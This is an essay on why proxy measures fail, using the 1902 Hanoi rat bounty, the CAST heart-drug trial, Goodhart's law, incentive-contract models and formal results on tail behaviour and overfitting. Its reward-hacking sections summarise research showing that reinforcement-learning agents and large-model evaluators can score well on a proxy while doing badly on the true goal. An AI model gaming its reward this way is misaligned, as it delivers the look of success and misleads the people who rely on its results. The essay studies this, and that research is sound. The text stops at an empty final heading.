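# What makes a proxy measure flawed, and whether the verdict needs an independent ranking of outcomes

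## Proxies, targets and the charge of being flawed

A proxy measure is a number or sign that people use in place of something they cannot observe or cannot state exactly. Schools use test scores in place of knowledge, and research funders use publication counts in place of good research. In an interview with the University of Bonn (2023), a scientist who studies such measures said that people use indicators because nobody can assess the underlying goal perfectly.

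Critics call many of these measures flawed. A kitchen scale that reads ten grams heavy is flawed because its reading differs from the true weight, but writers on measurement disagree about what a test score should be compared with. Some hold that outcomes have a true order from better to worse, and that a flawed measure fails to follow it. Others think the charge means that a relation between two variables no longer holds, which one can say without any opinion about what is better. A third group denies that there is a single true order.

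### Rat tails in Hanoi

In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi feared that bubonic plague would arrive from southern China by ship and train. French researchers had recently traced the disease to rat fleas, and brown rats had settled in the sewers that the French had just built, so the city paid for dead rats. Michael Vann, the historian who pieced the story together from the archives, told Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* that officials did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall, so they asked for only the tails, at about a penny each. Tails came in by the thousand. After about three months the officials discovered live rats without tails, farms in the suburban villages where people bred rats for the bounty, and a black market that brought rats to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam. Vann told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that some people cut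 off the tail and let the rat go so that it could breed.

The file that started Vann's research contains about a hundred daily forms listing rats killed between April and July 1902. The totals start at a few hundred, often reach 7,000 to 14,000, and then drop, with no rats recorded on the last form. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902* puts the peak at 20,114, on 12 June, and attributes it to hired catchers, before the city opened the bounty to everyone. In his account to Franceschini, however, Vann links the large totals to the bounty itself.

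The evidence about living rats is weaker. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, write that the underground population "seemed unaffected". Saigoneer reports no noticeable difference in the number of rats or in the plague, and quotes Vann as saying that the spending was increasing the number of rats. These are impressions rather than counts, because the city could not count the rats in its sewers and counted tails instead.

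The tail count was the *proxy*, a measure that officials used to judge and steer something they did not observe. The *target* is what the users of a proxy want it to stand for, here the number of live rats in Hanoi. That number is a matter of fact, however hard to establish, but in other cases the target is itself a value, such as good education. John and colleagues, who call the target a "goal", note the same range, from goals as simple as fewer rats to ones as hard to define as social welfare.

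A target can also be a proxy for something else. Officials cared about live rats because they cared about plague, so the number of live rats was a proxy for the risk of an epidemic. Even an honest count of dead rats is a poor guide to the number still alive because, according to Saigoneer, a single pair can produce 35 to 70 young a year.

A *ranking* orders outcomes as better, worse or equal. In one invented outcome, people hand in 2,000 tails and 50,000 rats remain alive; in another, they hand in 200,000 tails and 60,000 rats remain. The second ranks higher if more tails are better, but the first ranks higher if fewer live rats are better. A ranking is *complete* if it compares every pair of outcomes and *partial* if it leaves some pairs uncompared. In Hanoi, the French eventually found it more effective to quarantine the sick, burn their belongings and often their homes, and seize the bodies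 of the dead, all of which angered the population. Some people will have a view on whether a city with less plague and burnt houses is better than one with more plague and its houses standing, but others may leave that pair uncompared.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) assumes a complete ranking of states. The "true goal" is a function G that gives a real number to each state in S, the set of possible states of a system, so G can compare any two states. The proxy is another such function, M. The regulator doesn't know enough to act on G, so they set a threshold c and admit only the states where M is at least c.

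*Standard* is the broadest of these terms and covers whatever someone judges the proxy against, whether a ranking, a purpose, a second measure, or the considered judgement of someone who has looked into the matter. An official who saw a tailless rat run past could judge the tail count by the purpose of the bounty. Part of the dispute is whether that purpose already contains a small ranking, with fewer rats above more. A standard is *independent* if the proxy does not define it and using the proxy does not produce it. A clerk's estimate of the remaining rats would not be independent if it came from subtracting tails, but an estimate from traps set in the sewers would be.

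### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The general pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who coined it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an online repost of a first-person account that is evidently his own, gives the background. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by managing the quantity of money. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of adding up the money in an economy) whose relation to nominal incomes had looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 could explain some of the damage, but the breakdown seemed most extreme in the aggregates that the banks had chosen. This led Goodhart to remark that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse"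 once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous, throwaway line and based it on limited observation rather than deeper analysis.

The wording that most people now know came two decades later. In a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’* (online 2009), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the figure that people try to hit, so in Hanoi it would be the tail count and not the live rats.)

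Manheim and Garrabrant note that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's. The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more governments use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Goodhart's sentence is about what happens to a regularity. Someone with no opinion on whether inflation is bad could test it by estimating the relation between money and incomes before and after a central bank starts using that relation to set policy. "Collapse" need only mean that the estimate changes a great deal. Strathern's word "good" does appraise the measure, though perhaps only for accuracy, as when we call a thermometer good. Campbell's "corrupt" is harder to read as a claim about accuracy alone, because he applied it to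 the social process as well as to the indicator, and a change in how police officers or teachers work is not in itself a corruption of their work.

Writers have since mixed up the three wordings. John and colleagues credit Strathern's sentence to Goodhart and Strathern jointly. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship, define the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, which is a different claim. Goodhart (2006), an article on inflation in the euro area, keeps to the wording about a statistical regularity. The newsletter essay *goodhart as epistemologist* notes the slip from "statistical regularity" to "measure". A companion piece, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, argues that the later wording cannot be right as it stands, because Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989,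 the start of modern inflation targeting, and so can hardly have opposed targets in general. This is good evidence about Goodhart's opinions but weaker evidence against Strathern's sentence, because a person may think a target worth having even though it damages the measure. Goodhart says in the reposted account that Strathern restated the same concept.

### Noise, pressure and the wrong target

Someone who calls the tail count flawed may have quite different complaints in mind, and evidence for one of them need not support another.

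The mildest charge is that the count was noisy. Catchers presumably killed some rats whose tails they never recovered, and a clerk with thousands of tails to count will make mistakes. These errors would have occurred even if the city had paid nobody and only wanted statistics. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure M as the goal G plus normally distributed noise. Suppose the noise averages zero, and G is also normally distributed, independent of the noise and equal to it in variance. A district that scores 100 points above average on M will then be, on average, 50 points above average on G, with noise accounting for the rest. High scorers still do better on G, on average, than low scorers, so the measure carries information.

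A more serious complaint is that the measure diverges from its target under pressure. Before the bounty, a severed tail was decent evidence of a dead rat, because hardly anybody had a reason to cut the tail off a live one. The bounty gave people a reason. John and colleagues call this divergence "proxy failure". They add that it is often only partial, and that it happens when nothing in the system counterbalances the pressure. This is a more guarded claim than Strathern's "ceases". On their account, selection by an imperfect proxy is enough to create the pressure, whether or not anyone intends to game it.

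Noise and pressure are hard to tell apart. Manheim and Garrabrant count selection for noise among their four mechanisms of Goodhart's law, so in their scheme a complaint about noise becomes a complaint about pressure as soon as someone selects on the measure. The same difficulty arises in Goodhart's own case. Each central bank had picked the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record, and the best record among noisy measures is usually partly luck. The chosen aggregates would probably have looked worse afterwards even if nobody had tried to control them. Pressure may well explain most of the decline, but we can't tell how much from the pattern Goodhart described.

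The remaining complaint is that the target may not have been worth having, even if the measure was accurate. Given an honest clerk and an exact census of living rats, a critic could still object that the city should have tracked plague cases instead. Another could object to the priorities of a government that gave French villas running water and flush toilets while most Vietnamese and Chinese residents fetched their water from public fountains. Vann told Saigoneer the affair was a story of "the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful", and it is not obvious that anything went wrong from the rat farmers' point of view.

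Because one target can serve a further one, the same facts can support more than one of these complaints. Suppose that the number of rats had fallen and the plague had spread anyway. A person who took the number of live rats as the target would say that the count had worked but the target was a poor one. If the target was plague, however, the count had diverged from it.

### Three demands in one

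The claim that a verdict of "flawed" needs an independent ranking of outcomes includes three requirements, and one can accept some and reject the others.

A critic of the tail count may need to rank outcomes, at least roughly, for the criticism to make sense. Or it may be enough to point to a purpose the count was meant to serve, or to a correlation that used to hold and no longer does.

If the verdict needs a ranking of outcomes, that ranking may or may not have to be one of value. A zoologist could order possible outcomes from the fewest live rats to the most without preferring either end. The order becomes a ranking of value only with the further claim that fewer rats are better, and the fact that French officials wanted fewer does not by itself establish that claim.

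The demand for independence is easiest to see in a case Campbell described. Private contractors in Texarkana, in the United States, taught children who had fallen behind, for a fee that depended on each child's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, and defended themselves by pointing out that the agreed goal was, by definition, a better score on that test. Campbell reported that people generally thought this scandalous. But if the score defines success, it can't fail to measure success, so anyone who calls it a bad measure of the children's progress needs a standard other than the score.

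Those who think a flawed proxy departs from a true ranking accept all three demands. Those who treat failure as a technical matter reject the demand for value. They need only an ordering by quantity and a second variable measurable separately from the proxy. Those who deny that there is a single true ranking keep the appeal to value but drop the demand for one ranking that settles every case. They look for independence in the differences between standards.

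## The view that a flawed proxy departs from a true ranking

If test scores in a school rise while the pupils' knowledge falls, the disagreement alone does not show which of the two is flawed. A critic who faults the scores has to explain why they should be judged by the knowledge rather than the reverse. Those who think of failure as departure from a true ranking answer that it is better for pupils to know more, and that high scores are worth having only to the extent that they accompany knowledge. They hold that without some fact about which outcomes are better, the two measures would differ but neither could be said to have failed.

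### The CAST heart-drug trial

In medicine, the ranking of outcomes is sometimes beyond dispute. Some heart attack survivors have extra, early beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and a higher risk of sudden death. Certain drugs suppress these beats. Doctors can count these beats with a portable recorder long before they can tell whether patients live longer, so the count was a natural proxy for the risk. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the beats would improve survival.

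According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400. *Preliminary report* (1989), which gives the trial's early results, describes patients with at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none. Before randomisation, doctors openly gave each patient encainide, flecainide or moricizine and checked the recordings. Of the 2,309 patients recruited by the end of March 1989, 1,727 responded to one of the drugs, and only they entered the blinded comparison with placebo. Everyone who took an active drug in that comparison had therefore already improved on the proxy.

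After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 per cent). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The drugs were supposed to prevent events such as non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, but there were 33 of these among patients on the drugs and 9 among those on placebo. The investigators withdrew both drugs in April 1989. Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators continued to test moricizine in a second phase. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they changed the protocol for this phase to try to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They stopped this phase early too,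 in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

We don't need a theory of value to judge that the deaths mattered more than the beats. The ranking is firmer here than in many medical trials because the patients chosen had few symptoms to relieve, so there was very little benefit to weigh against the deaths. For other patients, a drug that shortens life may still be worth taking if it relieves pain or breathlessness, and they can reasonably disagree about that trade-off.

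Suppose an exterminator had fed the same compounds to rats in the Hanoi sewers and found that they steadied the rats' heartbeats but more than doubled their death rate. Steadier heartbeats would have accompanied more deaths, just as in the trial, but the exterminator would have had no complaint. The two cases differ in which outcome is better. One can fairly object that the exterminator never used heartbeats as a proxy for survival, so no proxy failed. But he had no use for such a proxy because he did not want the rats to survive, so the choice of target already reflects a preference about outcomes.

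### Goals in the four variants of Goodhart's law

Formal work on proxies uses a symbol for the true ranking. In Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when the statistical relationship between a proxy and the optimiser's intended goal collapses under optimisation. They distinguish four variants, and the goal, written G, appears in all of them.

In the *regressional* variant, the measure M equals G plus an error, so selecting for high M also selects for noise. In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes the system into unusual states where the relation between M and G differs from the one observed in ordinary states. For example, if a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit, the link between measured speed and damage changes above that limit. In the *causal* variant, the regulator's own action breaks the connection between M and G. A teacher who alters the marks,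 for example, raises M without changing G, the pupils' learning. In the *adversarial* variant, another agent with a different goal exploits the regulator's use of M.

CAST fits the causal variant best because the link between extra heartbeats and sudden death came from observing patients, whereas the drugs intervened on the heartbeats.

The adversarial models need two goal terms, one for the regulator and one for the agent. The same event can therefore be a loss by the regulator's goal and a gain by the agent's, as the rat farms were a loss for the French and a gain for the farmers. Manheim and Garrabrant count such an event as a Goodhart effect because the regulator's goal suffers, but nothing in the formulas justifies taking the regulator's side. The formulas do require the proxy to be related to somebody's goal, and G in these models is explicitly "the true goal of the regulator", which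 is narrower than the true worth of an outcome.

### Baker's measure of distortion

Economists who study pay have measured how far a proxy departs from what it stands for. In their models, a *principal*, such as an employer, pays an *agent*, such as an employee, according to a performance measure. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterises such measures by their distortion and their risk. Risk comes from events that the agent cannot control. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, follow Baker in using an angle to measure distortion.

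Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, works through a version with two tasks. Leaving out noise, the agent's efforts a₁ and a₂ produce

y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂,

where y is the agent's total contribution and p is measured performance. The pair f = (f₁, f₂) records what a unit of each effort is worth to the principal, and g = (g₁, g₂) records what it adds to the measure. If we draw f and g as arrows from the same point, distortion is the angle θ between them:

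cos θ = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (|f| |g|),

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows. The measure is perfectly aligned when the angle is zero.

In a school where a unit of effort on reading is worth 4 and a unit on arithmetic is worth 3, f = (4, 3). A test that covers both subjects but reverses the weights has g = (3, 4). The cosine of the angle between f and g is 24/25, or 0.96, and the angle is about 16 degrees. A test of arithmetic alone, with g = (0, 5), has a cosine of 0.6 and an angle of about 53 degrees. A test with g = (8, 6) has no distortion. It doubles every mark, which the school can correct by halving the bonus per mark.

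Gibbons assumes that the teacher is indifferent to risk and that each effort costs half its square. The best bonus rate is then cos θ multiplied by |f|/|g|, which is 0.96 for the first test and 0.6 for the second. It follows that the total surplus at the best bonus rate, the value of the work minus the cost of the effort, is proportional to the square of the cosine. The test with reversed weights therefore allows 92 per cent of the surplus possible with a perfectly aligned test, and the arithmetic test allows 36 per cent.

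Gibbons credits Baker with clarifying that a performance measure can correlate highly with y and still badly distort incentives. A division's earnings and its firm's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, yet a manager paid on earnings has a reason to neglect the long-term actions that the share price reflects. Correlation alone is therefore a poor basis for judging a proxy. Finding the angle requires knowing f, which represents what the principal values.

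A distorted measure can still be the right one to use. Kaarbøe and Olsen add a signal of quality that no court could enforce but that affects the agent's career, so the agent already has a reason to work on quality. If that signal is poorly aligned with the true value, a contract that rewards quantity may do more good than one based on a balanced measure, because it offsets the career incentive. But Kaarbøe and Olsen judge the benefit by total surplus, which includes y, so they still rely on the principal's values.

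### Hackable pairs of reward functions

In reinforcement learning, engineers train an agent by giving it numerical rewards. The reward they can compute is usually a proxy for the *true reward*, the function that expresses what they want. *Reward hacking* happens when optimising the proxy leads to poor results as measured by the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer what they describe as the first formal definition.

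A *policy* is a rule by which an agent chooses its actions in each situation. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under the first reward function, with later rewards counting for less, and J₂(π) for the same total under the second. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

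Two reward functions are hackable if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the value under one function and lower it under the other. If no pair of policies in the set allows this, the functions are *unhackable*. A proxy can therefore assign equal value to two policies that differ in value under the true reward function and still be unhackable.

Suppose a teacher has three policies: skip the lesson (a), teach the subject (b), or drill the class on past papers (c). The proxy, a graded test, ranks c over b over a, while the true reward ranks b over c over a. Moving from a to either b or c raises both the proxy and the true reward. Moving from b to c raises the proxy but lowers the true reward, which makes the proxy and true reward a hackable pair. If a learner went from a to b and then to c, the test score would rise at both steps, so no one could tell from the score alone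 that only the first was a real improvement.

Three policies can be ranked in thirteen ways if ties are allowed. Only four of these rankings are unhackable against the true order b, c, a: that order itself, and the same order with b and c tied, with c and a tied, or with all three tied. A reward that ties all three is useless for choosing a policy, and Skalse and colleagues call it *trivial*.

Their example of a cleaning robot shows that the verdict depends on the true reward. The robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the proxy gives one point for each. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. The robot, the house and the proxy are the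 same in both cases, so someone who knew everything about them but nothing about the value of a clean kitchen could not tell whether the proxy was hackable.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

In the three-policy example, a designer can make the proxy safe by removing the distinctions it gets wrong. A pass-or-fail test would tie b with c, so no pair of the three policies would be hackable. This fix fails when the teacher can also mix policies, for instance by teaching the subject with probability four in five and skipping the lesson otherwise. The values below are invented.

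| Policy | True reward | Graded test | Pass-or-fail test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: skip the lesson | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b: teach the subject | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| c: drill past papers | 6 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| b with probability 4/5, otherwise a | 8 | 6.4 | 8 | 8 |

The mixture has a true reward of 8 and drilling has 6, but all three tests rank drilling above the mixture. The pass-or-fail test was safe when the teacher had only three policies, and it becomes hackable once the teacher can choose among their mixtures. The harder test also becomes hackable, even though it puts a, b and c in the right order.

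Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally in environments with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current state and action, and policies choose by the current state alone. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*. Roughly, this means that the set includes a policy whose action probabilities can all be shifted slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set. Any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on such a set must rank all its policies identically. (They state the result more loosely in the abstract, as requiring one of the functions to be constant.) The only safe proxies are then those that reproduce the true order and those that rate all policies equally.

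The reason is that expected reward is linear. To find a policy's value, one counts how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less, multiplies each count by the reward for that action in that state, and adds the results. Each policy is thus a point in a space of visit counts, and the policies with the same value as a given policy under one reward function lie on a flat surface through its point. A second reward function has its own flat surface through the same point. If the two surfaces differ, they cross, and one reward is higher than at the point and the other lower in a wedge between them. A set of policies with some volume around the point includes policies in that wedge, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. The pair avoids this only if the surfaces coincide, and linearity then extends the agreement from that small neighbourhood to the whole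 set.

In the table, the wedge for the pass-or-fail test contains every mixture of a and b in which the teacher teaches between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. All of these mixtures are better than drilling by the true ranking but score lower on the test.

Baker's model has the same geometry, and even a small angle between f and g lets the measure rise while the true value falls. With f = (4, 3) for the school's value and g = (3, 4) for the expected test score, a teacher who gives up four units of effort on reading and adds five on arithmetic raises the score by 8 and lowers the value by 1. For Baker the size of the angle matters, and an angle of 16 degrees loses the school rather little value. Hackability is a yes-or-no property, so the same test counts as hackable however small the loss.

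Restricting the policies does not help unless the restriction is severe. The theorem still applies if the agent considers only policies that are nearly the best by the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain an open set. However, if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them have different visit counts, every reward function has some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to it.

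The definition counts any bad change of policy that exists, whether or not training would ever find it. Skalse and colleagues concede that this is "arguably too strict". For example, it counts against a dishwashing proxy that a policy solving climate change would get a low proxy reward, though an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find such a policy. They suggest counting only the pairs of policies whose true rewards differ by more than some margin, or weighting pairs by the chance that training meets them. The first change relies even more on the true reward than the original definition does, because it needs the size of each difference as well as its direction.

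### The definitions in current use

The strict definition is still the usual starting point. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it canonical while noting its strictness. One proof in the paper narrows the set to two policies, the best one according to the proxy and a reference policy, and shows that a learned proxy is not hackable on that set. This is legitimate because hackability is always relative to a set of policies, but the guarantee covers only those two.

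*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, April 2026) surveys the systems that companies now train with human feedback, feedback from other models, and automatic checks. For a prompt x and an output y, it writes r*(x, y) for the "true, unobserved objective" and r̃(x, y) for the proxy. Under its definition, misspecification occurs whenever r̃ fails to preserve the ordering that r* induces. The survey also defines a "proxy gap", r* minus r̃, but a gap alone does not make a proxy misspecified. A proxy that scores every output five points too low has a gap of five everywhere, yet it is not misspecified because it preserves the ordering.

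A proxy can meet the survey's condition and still be hackable, because the condition concerns the order of outputs, while Skalse and colleagues' definition concerns the order of policies. If we treat the teacher's three choices as outputs, the harder test in the table preserves their order and so meets the survey's condition. But the test is hackable because it ranks drilling above the mixture.

Wang and colleagues explain reward hacking as a result of compression. In their account, an evaluator reduces a rich human objective to a single score, and may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Calling this loss of information harmful assumes that the difference between the two arguments matters. A score that didn't depend on typeface would also lose information, but hardly anyone would consider that loss harmful.

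### What makes the true reward true

None of these definitions specifies where the true reward comes from. This doesn't matter in CAST, because deaths are countable and everyone agrees that they are bad. The formal papers mention a standard only in passing, and not always the same one. For Manheim and Garrabrant it is what the regulator intends, for Gibbons it is everything the principal cares about except wages, and for Wang and colleagues it is what developers actually want. Skalse and colleagues begin with what users intend and later discuss "broad human values". A developer who wants long conversations and a user who wants a quick answer would rank the same outputs differently, so a proxy could preserve the developer's ranking and violate the user's.

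If the true reward is whatever the person in charge wants, "flawed" means "bad for that person's purposes". That standard is independent of the measure, but it depends entirely on that person's preferences, and someone with other preferences has no reason to accept the verdict. If "true" means more than that, someone has to say what else makes a ranking correct. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars doubt whether rewards can express human values at all.

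The formalism in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" does little to settle which reward function is the true one. Hackability is symmetric, so exchanging the proxy and the true reward leaves the pair exactly as hackable as before. The paper describes this as counter-intuitive, since its motivation distinguishes the two. It also proves that any policy is optimal under some reward function, such as one that gives zero for every action the policy might take and minus one for all the others. A teacher who skips every lesson therefore does perfectly under some reward function, and nothing in the definitions prevents that function from being the true one. We rule it out because we already think that children should learn something at school.

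The drugs in CAST were dangerous before anyone had counted the deaths, and a defender can say that a true reward may likewise exist even if nobody can observe it. But the analogy works only if there is a single true ranking to discover, which is the point in doubt. A more modest and unobjectionable defence is that the definitions only state what it means for a proxy to depart from a true reward, if there is one. But the theorem about hackable pairs cannot show that a true ranking exists, or that every charge of failure depends on one, because it holds for any two reward functions, whether or not either deserves to be called true.

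## The view that failure is a technical matter

An engineer can report that a pressure gauge has failed without any opinion on whether high pressure is good. On the technical view, anyone who can measure a proxy and its target can likewise find out whether the relation between them still holds.

### Goodhart's money and the Lucas critique

Goodhart's monetary case fits this view. The link between money and incomes broke down after central banks began to rely on it. This could happen if a central bank held down one kind of deposit to slow spending, because banks and their customers would then have a reason to switch to another kind that the official total leaves out. The total would stop growing while people went on spending.

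The American economist Robert Lucas turned this sort of problem into a general objection in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Forecasters used past data to estimate how spending, hiring and investment responded to prices, taxes and interest rates, then used the estimates to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, and so changes the relationships the forecasters had estimated.

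A simple example with invented numbers shows how the correlation disappears. Firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake a general rise for extra demand for their own goods. In this example, output exceeds its normal level by 2 per cent for every percentage point of unexpected inflation. As long as people expect 2 per cent inflation, a statistician will find that 3 per cent inflation goes with output 2 per cent above normal, and 1 per cent inflation with output 2 per cent below. A government that trusts this pattern may aim for 5 per cent inflation and output 6 per cent above normal. The boom lasts until people come to expect 5 per cent inflation. The rule linking output to unexpected inflation still holds, but the inflation is no longer unexpected, so output returns to normal even though inflation remains higher than before.

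Nobody in this example cheats. John and colleagues list the Lucas critique among their cases of proxy failure, but they put "gamed" in scare quotes because people may simply be responding rationally to incentives. The argument also does not depend on whether booms are desirable, since an economist who dislikes them would make the same prediction.

In the Lucas critique, acting on a relation changes it. A proxy can also become a worse guide when people select the highest scores, even if its relation to the target stays the same. John and colleagues use this distinction to sort Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law. They treat the regressional and extremal variants as problems of inference, in which selection moves to a region where the proxy is less reliable. They treat the causal and adversarial variants as problems of control, in which using the proxy changes the world.

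### How much of a high score is noise

The simplest inference problem has an exact solution. In this problem, the proxy is M = G + ξ, where G is the target and ξ (xi) is noise independent of G. Both G and ξ are normally distributed with mean zero, and their variances are V and W respectively.

Someone who sees only M wants the best estimate of G. Try a fixed fraction of the score, kM, and choose k so that the error, G − kM, has no correlation with M:

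Cov(G − kM, M) = V − k(V + W) = 0, which gives k = V / (V + W).

For jointly normal variables, such as G and M, zero correlation implies independence. The error therefore averages zero at every value of M, and the expected target for a score of m is

E[G | M = m] = m × V / (V + W).

With equal variances the fraction is one half. G and ξ then have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each must account for half of it.

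G can be anything measurable, such as temperature. Suppose there are sensors at hundreds of sites across a district. The true temperatures vary around the district average with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the sensors' errors have the same standard deviation. A site whose sensor reads 6 degrees above average is then expected to be only 3 degrees above. A grower looking for a warm place to plant vines should halve the gap between the highest reading and the average, and a fishmonger looking for a cold place to build a store should do the same with the lowest reading, because the calculation doesn't depend on which temperature anyone prefers.

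### Thick and thin tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from the same equation but let the discrepancy ξ follow other distributions. They take the fraction α of cases with the highest M and examine how the correlation between M and G within that group changes as α shrinks. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if the correlation falls to about zero, because raising M further is then useless for the goal, and *strong* if it turns negative, because raising M further then does harm. The outcome depends on the *tail* of the discrepancy, meaning how fast the probability of a very large discrepancy falls off.

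In their simplest case, G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponential, so its tail shrinks by the same factor with each equal step outwards. A candidate with true value g clears a bar m only if its discrepancy is at least m − g. Once the bar is well above 1, raising it further cuts every candidate's chance of clearing it by the same factor, so the mix of candidates that clear it stays the same. If the discrepancy averages 0.1, their average G stays at 0.90 however high the bar goes.

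A *power law* has a much thicker tail. If G still lies between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy x has a probability density proportional to x to the power −3.5, a candidate with G = 1 is about twice as likely as one with G = 0 to clear a bar of 4, but only 2.5 per cent more likely to clear a bar of 101. Every candidate that clears the higher bar does so because of an enormous discrepancy, so the selection is almost random with respect to G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plot for this case shows the expected goal rising as selection tightens, then dropping sharply towards its level without any selection.

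As the bar rises, the correlation between G and score turns negative among the candidates that clear it, because under a power law, candidates that need more luck to clear the bar tend to exceed it by more. At a bar of 4, the candidates that clear it average a score of 6 if they have G = 1 and 6.5 if they have G = 0.25.

How selective one can safely be therefore depends on the tails of the distributions. Suppose that M and G have a correlation of 0.99 over all cases. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule allows selection down to about the top one in 50 billion before the correlation fades. If the discrepancy has a thick tail, they warn that selecting fewer than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. With such a tail, safely picking the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. But if the goal follows a power law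 with a thicker tail than the discrepancy's, the correlation among the top cases tends to 1, because the most extreme scores then come from extreme values of G. Such a measure becomes a better guide under selection, which is an exception to Strathern's sentence.

"Weak" is a slightly misleading label for the normal case. The correlation among the top scorers falls towards zero, very slowly, because the selected scores lie close together. The formula derived above still holds, so a higher score still brings a proportionally higher expected target. The same effect occurs with a thermometer whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. In a shed where the temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, its readings correlate almost perfectly (0.999) with the temperature. In a cellar where that figure is 0.1 degrees, the correlation is about 0.45, although the thermometer is just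 as accurate there. A fall in correlation is therefore weak evidence of a fault unless one also knows what happened to the expected target.

These results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a worst case without that assumption. In it, the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G, but its tail is thicker where G is lower. As scores rise, they therefore come from ever lower values of G, and the expected value of G falls without limit.

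El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a less contrived example, a toy simulation of a recommendation algorithm. The user's stated preference drifts towards whatever the algorithm has already shown, and the measure gives the user's own taste ten times too much weight relative to this drift. Across 100,000 random settings, the best value of the goal was 56,539. The setting with the highest measure reached only 986 on the goal, although the correlation between measure and goal was 0.8. They say that this is not compelling evidence about real systems.

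Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence between the goal and the discrepancy more generally. They find that this dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. For a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed discrepancy, they give an example where over-optimisation occurs "at a rate inversely proportional to the heavy tailedness ...". The example proves that this can happen, but not how often it does. The light-tailed result is more reassuring, because the errors of measures in real use are rarely independent of the thing measured.

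### Overfitting

In machine learning, a model *overfits* when it fits its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat this as an instance of Goodhart's law, in which G is the model's expected performance on new data and M is its performance on the training sample. Selection alone can produce a gap between M and G. If a hundred programs guess at random on twenty yes-or-no questions, the best of them will usually get fifteen or more right, but it will get about half of any new questions right.

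Overfitting is probably the best example for the technical view, because people can diagnose it whether or not they want the model to succeed. A burglar might train a model to predict which houses are empty, and it might fit last summer's data perfectly but be useless this summer. The householders would be glad that it failed, but they would still agree that it had overfitted.

The pattern is less regular than the name "law" suggests. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that today's neural networks usually perform best when they have far more parameters than the data seem to require and fit the training data perfectly. In *double descent*, as the training error falls, the error on new data falls, rises, and then falls again. Someone who stopped at the first sign of overfitting would miss the second improvement. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not claim they can predict these changes, so classing overfitting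 under Goodhart's law so far describes it more than it explains it.

### Divergence and failure

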